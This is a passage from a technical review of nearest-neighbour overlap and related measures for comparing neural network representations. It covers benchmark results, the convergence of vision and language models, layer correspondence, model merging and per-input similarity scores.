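| Outputs (labels) | 0.23 / 0.43 | 0.01 / 0.17 | −0.06 / 0.30 | −0.17 / 0.15 |
| Random labels | 0.89 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.96 |
| Shortcut | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.57 / 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.81 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.49 | 0.47 / 0.89 |
| Layers | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

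### Differences in outputs

The output test is the most directly relevant to functional similarity. On ImageNet-100, Jaccard similarity tracked differences in outputs better than the other three measures in the table. On CIFAR-100, it tracked differences in probabilities about as well as CKA and less well than Procrustes, but it tracked differences in labels better than both.

These correlations are modest. Suppose we pick two pairs of models at random and guess that the pair with the higher Jaccard similarity also has the more similar probabilities. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, this guess is right about 61% of the time when the rank correlation is 0.32 and about 67% of the time when it is 0.48.

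The results also vary widely between architectures. On ImageNet-100, the correlation with differences in probabilities was 0.47 for the smaller vision transformer and −0.30 for the larger one, where a higher Jaccard similarity went with less similar outputs. Ten models form only 45 pairs, and each model appears in nine of them, so some of this variation is probably noise. On CIFAR-100, the correlation for the larger transformer was 0.92, but CKA reached 0.89 for the same models, and both measures correlated almost as strongly with the models' differences in accuracy. A few of the ten models were probably much worse than the rest, a difference that almost any measure would detect.

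Comparing only which neighbours were in each set worked better than two measures that use more information about the neighbours. Rank similarity, which takes their order into account, had a median correlation with differences in probabilities of 0.01 on ImageNet-100 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100. Second-order cosine similarity had median correlations of 0.07 and 0.38, respectively.

No measure did well on accuracy gaps. This is unsurprising, because two models can have the same accuracy and make quite different errors.

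### Random labels and shortcuts

In the tests with randomised labels, CKA did somewhat better than Jaccard similarity. On ImageNet-100, CKA separated the groups perfectly for all five convolutional networks, while Jaccard similarity did so for only two and scored 0.73 for ResNet-34. On CIFAR-100, Jaccard similarity scored only 0.42 for ResNet-18 and CKA only 0.45.

A low result on this test may not be a fault in neighbour overlap. The test assumes that two networks trained on mostly random labels resemble each other more than either resembles a normal network. But such networks have largely memorised noise, and there is little reason for them to place the same images next to each other. The table difference did best, perhaps because it doesn't adjust for scale, so networks whose features are spread out to a similar extent can look alike even if they arrange the images differently.

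The shortcut test was much easier. Its evaluation images had dots of random colours. A network that relies on the dot tends to group images by the dot's colour, while one that ignores it groups them by content, so their neighbour sets should differ greatly. Jaccard similarity separated the groups of networks perfectly for six of the seven architectures on both datasets, and scored 0.90 and 0.79 for the larger vision transformer. CKA did almost as well.

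Neighbour overlap can reveal that two classifiers use different cues only if the evaluation set contains images on which the cues conflict. If every dot had matched the label, grouping by colour and grouping by content would have given the same classes, and the neighbour sets could have overlapped much more.

The benchmark also kept only groups of models whose accuracies clearly differed. For the shortcut test on images, for example, it dropped the models trained with 25% and 50% matching dots. The results therefore show only that the scores detect fairly large differences in training.

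### Noise, layers and the overall ranking

Jaccard similarity identified the amount of noise in the training images better than CKA did. The gap was widest for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where Jaccard similarity scored 0.81 and CKA scored 0.45.

In the layer test, the better measure depended on the architecture, which the median doesn't show. Jaccard similarity ordered the layers of both VGGs perfectly, while CKA scored 0.88 and 0.93. CKA did better on the three ResNets, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.55 to 0.75 for Jaccard similarity.

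*ReSi* also ranks the 24 measures by their median rank over all combinations of test, dataset and architecture:

| Measure | Images | Text | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 1st | 12th | 7th |
| Second-order cosine similarity | 5th | 11th | 1st |
| Rank similarity | 7th | 14th | 6th |
| CKA | 8th | 1st | 11th |

Even within one kind of data, the ranking of similarity measures can change from task to task. For BERT models that classify the sentiment of film reviews, Jaccard similarity had a correlation of 0.54 with differences in probabilities, and CKA had 0.48. For the same architecture on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the correlations were 0.13 for Jaccard similarity and 0.30 for CKA.

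*ReSi* recommends Jaccard similarity for image models, especially when the goal is agreement with output differences. That is reasonable advice for comparing models of one architecture at their last layer. The benchmark used only k = 10, so it doesn't show whether a neighbourhood as large as a class would do better or worse.

### Nineteen models and nine measures of behaviour

A second large comparison favours global measures. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 vision models of many architectures, some of them untrained. They trained a linear classifier on each model's features from before the output layer, then compared the classifiers' decisions using nine behavioural measures, including error consistency. They repeated this on 20 datasets, most of which contained altered images such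 as sketches, silhouettes or photographs with added noise.

Each measure, whether of features or of behaviour, gives a table of similarities between all pairs of models. Bo and colleagues then computed how strongly the table from each feature measure correlates with the average behavioural table:

| Feature measure | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.66 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.53 |
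| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Representational similarity analysis compares how two models rank all pairs of inputs by similarity. Linear predictivity measures how well a linear map can predict one model's features from the other's.

Bo and colleagues tested neighbour overlap with k from 10 to 200, but it was not among the three measures they singled out as tracking behaviour best. Those three all use the arrangement of the whole evaluation set.

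This seems to conflict with *ReSi*, where Jaccard similarity tracked outputs better than CKA on images. The most likely reason is that the studies compare very different collections of models. *ReSi* compares models that differ only in random seed, whereas the largest contrast in Bo and colleagues' collection is between trained and untrained networks.

To measure how well each score separates two kinds of model pair, Bo and colleagues divided the gap between the average scores by their typical spread. For trained against untrained models, this ratio was at least 1.68 for every behavioural measure. For convolutional networks against transformers, it was at most 0.61. The behavioural tables therefore mainly reflect whether a model is trained. Procrustes had a ratio of 3.73 for trained against untrained models, while CCA had only 0.57. A measure can thus score high in this study by detecting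 a difference that can be found without a similarity score. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mostly coarse distinctions.

The results of neighbour overlap also depended little on the choice of layer. Bo and colleagues recomputed the similarity tables from layers 60%, 70% and 80% of the way through each network and correlated them with the tables from the layer before the output. The correlations were 0.90, 0.89 and 0.87 for neighbour overlap at k = 10, and 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 for CKA. Picking a different late layer is therefore less likely to change which models look most alike under neighbour overlap than under CKA.

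### When measures agree with each other

Huh and colleagues tested whether several measures rank pairs of models in the same order, in which case the choice of measure would matter little. They used 78 vision models and evaluation sets of different sizes. Most of the measures were highly correlated with each other, and every correlation had a p-value below about 10<sup>−104</sup>.

The small p-values are weak evidence that the measures agree closely. The 78 models form 3,003 pairs, and with that many pairs a rank correlation of about 0.4 is enough for a p-value that small. Two measures with a correlation of 0.4 would still often disagree about which of two pairs of models is more alike.

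The collection was also very varied, with 17 vision transformers trained by different methods, 11 ResNet-50s and 49 ResNet-18s trained on real or synthetic images, and one untrained ResNet-50. Many pairs differ so much that almost any measure will rank them low in similarity. (These 78 models also provided evidence that more competent models are more alike.) Bo and colleagues found weaker agreement between feature measures on their 19 models. The tables from different feature measures had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.85 for those from behavioural measures.

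Agreement among measures makes a finding more robust, because the result doesn't depend on one researcher's choice of score. It can't show that any of the measures is right, since they may all respond to the same irrelevant property.

### Same behaviour, different internals

The tests so far mostly check whether a score falls when models behave differently. They provide little evidence about how the score responds when two models behave alike but have different features. *ReSi* acknowledges that such pairs could cause errors in its own tests.

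The linear networks of Braun and colleagues are the extreme case. Robustness to noise in the weights rules out their odder arrangements of features, but robustness to noise in the input does not, and neither does a low error on new data. Two separately trained networks may therefore have similar features because training favours certain solutions, not because the task requires them.

*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) shows a milder version in a small experiment with ordinary trained networks. Two networks learned the boundary of an ellipse, each with about 0.99 accuracy. Each hidden neuron defines a straight line in the plane, and neurons with the same number had lines in different places in the two networks. This alone doesn't imply a low neighbour overlap, because the overlap doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. Even if no neuron in one network matches a neuron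 in the other, the two sets of lines may still keep the same points close together.

Such differences are to be expected when the labels are coarse. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that two sets of features that are equally useful for a detailed task are also equally useful for any coarser version of it. For example, features that are equally good for telling dog breeds apart are equally good for telling dogs from cats. The reverse doesn't hold, because two cat-and-dog classifiers may do their job equally well even if only one of them separates breeds in its features. A dog's neighbour set would then contain different dogs in each classifier, with no effect on the labels.

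*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that equal outputs are not enough for two models to count as functionally similar, and that they must also rely on similar cues in the input. It criticizes model stitching, which feeds the features of one network into the later layers of another and checks whether the combination still works. The combination can work even if the two networks rely on different cues. Low feature overlap between two classifiers that give the same labels could therefore be a useful warning under this stricter definition, although it would be a false alarm under the usual one, which requires only equal outputs.

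So low neighbour overlap between two classifiers' features is weak evidence that they behave differently. Their final layers may differ, so high overlap doesn't prove that they behave alike. If both models' outputs are available, comparing them directly shows whether the models behave alike, and comparing feature neighbours then shows whether they also organise the inputs in the same way.

### Which uses the tests support

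No measure does best in every test. For image classifiers, the strongest evidence supports using neighbour sets to detect differences in training, such as reliance on a shortcut or the amount of noise in the training images. Moderate evidence supports using them to rank models of one architecture by how similar their outputs are, and almost none supports using them to predict gaps in accuracy. For collections that mix very different models, Procrustes and CKA have tracked behaviour better than neighbour overlap has.

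All of this evidence is about ranking. A rank correlation shows whether pairs of classifiers with higher overlap tend to have more similar outputs, but not how similar the outputs are at a given overlap. For instance, we can't infer from these tests what share of inputs two classifiers agree on when their overlap is 0.4.

Anyone who needs a score for a particular purpose can run a small test of the same kind. For example, one could test whether neighbour overlap detects reliance on image backgrounds by training five classifiers on ordinary photographs and five on photographs with the backgrounds replaced at random, then checking whether the score separates the two groups. This would also show which k and layer work best for that purpose, which the published benchmarks don't establish.

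## What the score has shown across collections of models

A collection of m models has m(m−1)/2 pairs. The neighbour overlaps of all the pairs form a table with one row and one column per model, which researchers summarise in two main ways.

One way to summarise the overlaps in a collection of models is to sort the models into groups, for example by accuracy, and average the overlap over the pairs within each group. If the three pairs in a group of three models have overlaps of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the group's average is 0.5. This average measures how similar the models in a group are to each other, but not how similar they are to models in other groups.

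The other way is to draw a map on which similar models lie close together. This requires a distance between models, and Huh and colleagues use −log(overlap). With natural logarithms, an overlap of 1 gives a distance of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.3. Halving the overlap always adds 0.69, so a drop from 0.10 to 0.05 adds as much distance as a drop from 0.8 to 0.4.

Such a map can mislead because −log(overlap) doesn't behave like an ordinary distance. Suppose k is 2, and for every input, model B shares one neighbour with A and the other with C, while A and C share none. A and C are then both 0.69 away from B but infinitely far from each other, which no flat drawing can show. Using 1 − overlap as the distance avoids this problem, although showing many models in two dimensions still distorts the distances between them.

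### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues applied both methods to 78 vision models in 2024. They computed the overlap from internal features, with k = 10, on 1,000 scene photographs from Places-365. They measured competence on 19 other image-classification tasks. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on each model's features and counted the task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best model's performance.

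Models that solved more tasks overlapped more with each other on average. On the map, the strong models form a tight cluster and the weak ones are scattered. Huh and colleagues compare the strong models to the happy families of *Anna Karenina*, which are all alike.

Huh and colleagues' main explanation for why models converge is that each additional task rules out some ways of arranging the inputs, so fewer arrangements suit a model that must solve many tasks. They add that larger models are better at finding a good arrangement and that training favours simple ones. On this account, there is less reason to expect two classifiers trained for the same narrow task to converge, and they accept that specialised systems might not converge.

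The collection allows a simpler explanation. Nearly all of its 49 ResNet-18s were trained on different sets of images. Many of the weak models are therefore probably weak because their training images were unusual, which would also make them differ from each other. The strong models probably have more similar architectures and training data.

Architecture alone may account for some of the similarity. *To Align or Not to Align* measured the overlap between untrained vision models with random weights. Across 21 pairings of model families, this overlap had a correlation of 0.69 with the overlap between the trained models.

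### Shared data and shared tasks

Separating such causes requires training models for the purpose. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of ResNet-18 classifiers on the same classes but varied how many of their training images the two shared, from none to all.

In another experiment, both classifiers saw the same images, each containing a shape and a digit in some colour, but the overlap between their tasks varied. At the lowest overlap, one classifier learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the highest, both learned shape, digit and colour together.

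Similarity between internal features increased with both shared data and shared tasks, and most when the two were combined. Li and colleagues considered mutual k-NN among other scores, but their main results use CKA and so are only indirect evidence about neighbour overlap. The labelling experiment also changed the task's difficulty, from 8 or 10 classes at the lowest level to 800 at the highest. Classifiers that must separate 800 classes have to keep more detail about each image, which could make them more alike even without a shared task.

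### Language models and vision models

Comparing language models with vision models avoids some of these problems, because most of these models learned from only text or only images. Huh and colleagues compared internal features for 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, using the best-matching layers and k = 10. They measured each language model's quality by how few bits it needs to encode each byte of ordinary web text.

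The overlap between vision and language models rose roughly linearly with language-model quality, and it was also higher for better vision models. The highest score was 0.16, which means the two models shared 1.6 of ten neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference. The trend remains after calibration, but with k = 10 it disappears on sets of a million image-text pairs.

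Vision models from the CLIP family, which learned from images with captions, had the highest overlap with language models. This overlap dropped when they were trained further as ImageNet classifiers. *To Align or Not to Align* found the same drop at all three CLIP sizes it tested. Training a general model to classify can therefore change its nearest-neighbour sets, even if its architecture stays the same.

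The result also depends on how the caption's token vectors are combined into one. A language model produces a vector for each token (a word or part of a word). Huh and colleagues averaged these vectors over the caption. When they used only the last token's vector, they found no strong similarity to the vision models.

### A check on 55 language models

If overlap with vision models increases with language ability, newer and stronger language models should continue the trend. Koepke and colleagues tested this on 55 language models, 19 from the original study and 36 newer ones. They kept the original 1,024 pairs and k = 10, and used four sizes of DINOv2 as the vision models.

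For each of six language benchmarks, they fitted a straight line to the 19 original models that predicts overlap from benchmark performance. They then measured how well this line predicts the newer models' overlaps, using

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the overlap of model $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the line's prediction, and $\bar a$ is the average overlap of the models in the test. Perfect predictions give 1. A negative value means guessing the average for every model would have been more accurate than using the line.

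| Benchmark | What it tests | $R^2$, 19 original models | $R^2$, 36 newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wikitext | Predicting Wikipedia text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| ARC Challenge | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

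The trend partly continues on HellaSwag and Wikitext, but not on the four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. However, when Koepke and colleagues tested 25 newer models without instruction tuning or similar later training, and 20 with it, the values for HellaSwag and Wikitext were negative in both groups.

The overlap can still be rising when $R^2$ is negative. Suppose three newer models, in order of increasing ability, have overlaps of 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16, and the line predicts 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20. The overlap increases with ability, but $R^2$ is −13.5 because the line is too high and too steep. The fit for GSM8K was also poor to begin with, so its failure is weak evidence. ARC is a better test because the line fitted the original models well.

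Some newer models beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the original models, on a reasoning benchmark, but their overlap with DINOv2 was no higher. This is more direct evidence of a plateau. Koepke and colleagues also fitted flexible curves to calibrated scores from CKA and representational similarity analysis, and the curves flattened among the newer models on every benchmark.

The plateau may come from the vision models, which stayed the same throughout, or from the short Wikipedia captions, which leave out much of what an image shows. Either could limit the overlap however good the language model is. Koepke and colleagues leave scaling both kinds of model together to future work. Computing the score also requires access to a model's features, which excludes many of the strongest language models.

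### Matching layers across language models

The overlap can also be computed between every layer of one model and every layer of another. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* did this for 24 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It used 2,048 web texts, k = 10 and the internal features of each text's last token.

For one of the texts, which is about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share seven of the ten nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model share six, but layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model share none. So for this text, a layer can resemble a layer of another company's model more than it resembles a later layer of its own model.

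Across the collection, layers overlapped most with layers about equally far through the other model. In a table with one model's layers as rows and the other's as columns, the highest overlaps therefore lie along the diagonal. When Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) is compared with Mistral-7B (32 layers), the early layers match almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model correspond to a few in the smaller one. The diagonal pattern remained even with k = 1.

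To test the pattern, the study compared the average overlap near the diagonal with the average elsewhere. Adjacent layers resemble each other, so an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. The study therefore also built random tables from five-by-five blocks of the real table, which preserves the resemblance between adjacent layers but removes the diagonal pattern. The difference was significant for every pair of models, with p-values below 0.005.

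This test is loose for models of very different depth, because its diagonal band widens with the difference in the number of layers. For two models with 80 and 32 layers, the band covers 49 of the 80 rows in each column, or about 61% of the table. A significant result then shows only a rough correspondence in depth.

If the pattern also holds for image classifiers, one could compare layers at the same relative depth instead of searching all pairs for the highest score. This would avoid the inflation from picking the highest of many scores.

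### Choosing models to combine

*To Align or Not to Align* uses the score to predict which models will work well together. Its method, COMPASS, multiplies the overlap of two models, called ease, by an estimate of how much agreement their kinds of training allow, called the ceiling. The ceiling is based on the idea that longer training can't make two models' neighbour sets match if their training methods lead towards different sets.

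The first test connected 19 vision models to 10 text models, using 72 of the 190 possible pairs. For each pair, a simple adapter mapped both models' features into a common space. Success was measured as the share of images for which the correct caption ranked first. Ease was measured as the two models' overlap on 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, and the ceiling as the vision model's average overlap with all the text models.

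In the second test, the researchers trained 14 vision models on each of eight tasks, such as recognising digits, traffic signs or cars, which gave 112 image classifiers. They then made 392 merges by averaging the weights of pairs that came from the same starting model. They measured success as the share of accuracy that the merged model kept, averaged over the two tasks. A merged model that kept 80% of the original accuracy on one task and 50% on the other scored 0.65. They measured ease as the overlap of the two classifiers' internal features on 2,048 images of handwritten digits, even when neither had learned to recognise digits.

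These are the correlations between each predictor and success:

| Predictor | Finding captions, Flickr30k | Finding captions, COCO | Merging classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap alone (ease) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Ceiling alone | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| COMPASS (ease × ceiling) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

Neighbour overlap predicted success better than CKA in every test. The comparison on captions may favour neighbour overlap, however, because the researchers fitted each adapter to the pair of layers where it was highest. The score therefore helped determine the outcome it was supposed to predict.

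The ceiling for captions predicts success as well as the overlap of the specific pair does, even though it depends only on the vision model. Much of the overlap's predictive power may therefore come from some vision models suiting text better than others. But overlap also predicted which text models would work best within each family of vision models, with a median rank correlation of 0.80, so this isn't the full explanation.

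For merging, the definition of the ceiling is reversed to one minus the starting model's average overlap with other vision models, so models that differ more from the rest get a higher ceiling. *To Align or Not to Align* acknowledges that the ceiling needs a new definition for each application. The result for overlap alone is therefore easier to apply to other uses than the result for the full score.

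The high correlation for merging may arise because both classifiers in a pair start from the same weights. If training changes those weights only a little, the classifiers keep similar neighbours, and averaging their weights does little harm. Overlap might then mainly measure how far training moved the weights. It would still be useful for choosing which classifiers to merge, but the correlation wouldn't extend to classifiers with different starting weights.

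### Digit classifiers from different seeds

The formula can also compare the weights of two classifiers instead of their features or outputs. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, trained small networks on MNIST handwritten digits from different random seeds. Each network has ten output neurons, one per digit, each with 50 incoming weights. Lässig computed mutual k-NN on these weight vectors, so each digit's neighbours are other digits rather than images.

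The main experiment tested whether the similarities between the ten weight vectors alone reveal which digit each neuron stands for. When the neurons were shuffled, a trained decoder identified the digit in about 25% of cases for ordinary networks and 75% for networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The two kinds of network classified digits almost equally well.

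Networks whose weights had higher neighbour overlap across seeds were also easier to decode. This suggests that dropout makes the relations between classes more consistent across networks. But the comparison covers only three kinds of network, one of them untrained. With ten digits, the overlap expected by chance is also high, at k/9. The comparison doesn't show whether the networks place the same images near each other.

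### Scores for individual inputs

An average over thousands of inputs can hide where two models differ. An overlap of 0.5 could mean that the models share half the neighbours of every image, or all the neighbours of half the images and none for the rest. The scores of individual inputs distinguish these cases and need no extra computation, because the overlap is their average.

With k = 10, the score for a single image is noisy. Suppose two models share each of an image's ten neighbours with probability one half, independently of the others. About 107 out of 10,000 images would then have at most one shared neighbour by chance. Before interpreting a low score, one can check whether the image also scores low with a larger k or for other pairs of models.

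Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, propose a smoother score for individual inputs, called pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA). It starts from the same centred tables of similarities as CKA, $\bar K$ and $\bar L$, but compares only the rows for input $i$:

$$\mathrm{PNKA}(i)=\frac{\sum_j \bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_j \bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \bar L_{ij}^2}}.$$

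In the earlier example with two cats and a car, model A's row for the first cat is (4, 2, −6) and model B's is (9, −3, −6). The products of the matching entries add up to 66, and the lengths of the two rows multiply to 84, so the score is 0.79. The car also scores 0.79, but the second cat scores −0.79. Neighbour overlap at k = 1 also distinguishes the second cat from the other two photographs.

PNKA uses an input's similarity to all inputs, including distant ones, so it isn't strictly a neighbour measure. To check whether it still reflects neighbour overlap, Kolling and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and compared their last internal features on the 10,000 test images. Images with a higher PNKA also shared more nearest neighbours across the two models.

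Most images scored high, in line with the CKA of over 0.9 that earlier work had found for such pairs. But about 710 images scored below 0.85. The two classifiers disagreed most about the labels of these images, and most of them were misclassified. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* reports a similar association between few shared neighbours and errors, plausibly because ambiguous images lie between classes, where a small difference in training changes both their neighbours and their predicted label.

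Low-scoring inputs can therefore give a list of cases to inspect, even without labels. They can also show what a change to a model has done. Kolling and colleagues compared word vectors before and after three procedures for removing gender stereotypes. The words that changed most were those with a gender by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress", rather than stereotyped words such as "doctor" and "nurse", as one would expect. Two of the procedures had mainly strengthened the gender information in the words with a gender by definition, which a single average score would not have revealed.

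### Agreement, correctness and other data

A high overlap doesn't show that either model is right. In the ice-climbing example, many of the neighbours that the two language models share end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so the models may have matched the texts by this ending rather than by subject. Similarly, two classifiers trained on the same mislabelled photographs could share both neighbours and mistakes. Detecting such problems requires true labels or someone to inspect the neighbours.

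A high overlap on one set of inputs does not guarantee agreement on another. Kolling and colleagues altered 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images in various ways and compared classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The altered images had lower PNKA scores than the unaltered ones, so testing only on unaltered images would make the classifiers seem more alike than they are on altered ones.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* compared Gemma-2-9B before and after training to follow instructions. On ordinary web text, the two versions had similar neighbours at matching depths throughout the network. On prompts that test whether a model follows instructions, the overlap was much lower in the later layers. Testing only web text would have missed this difference.
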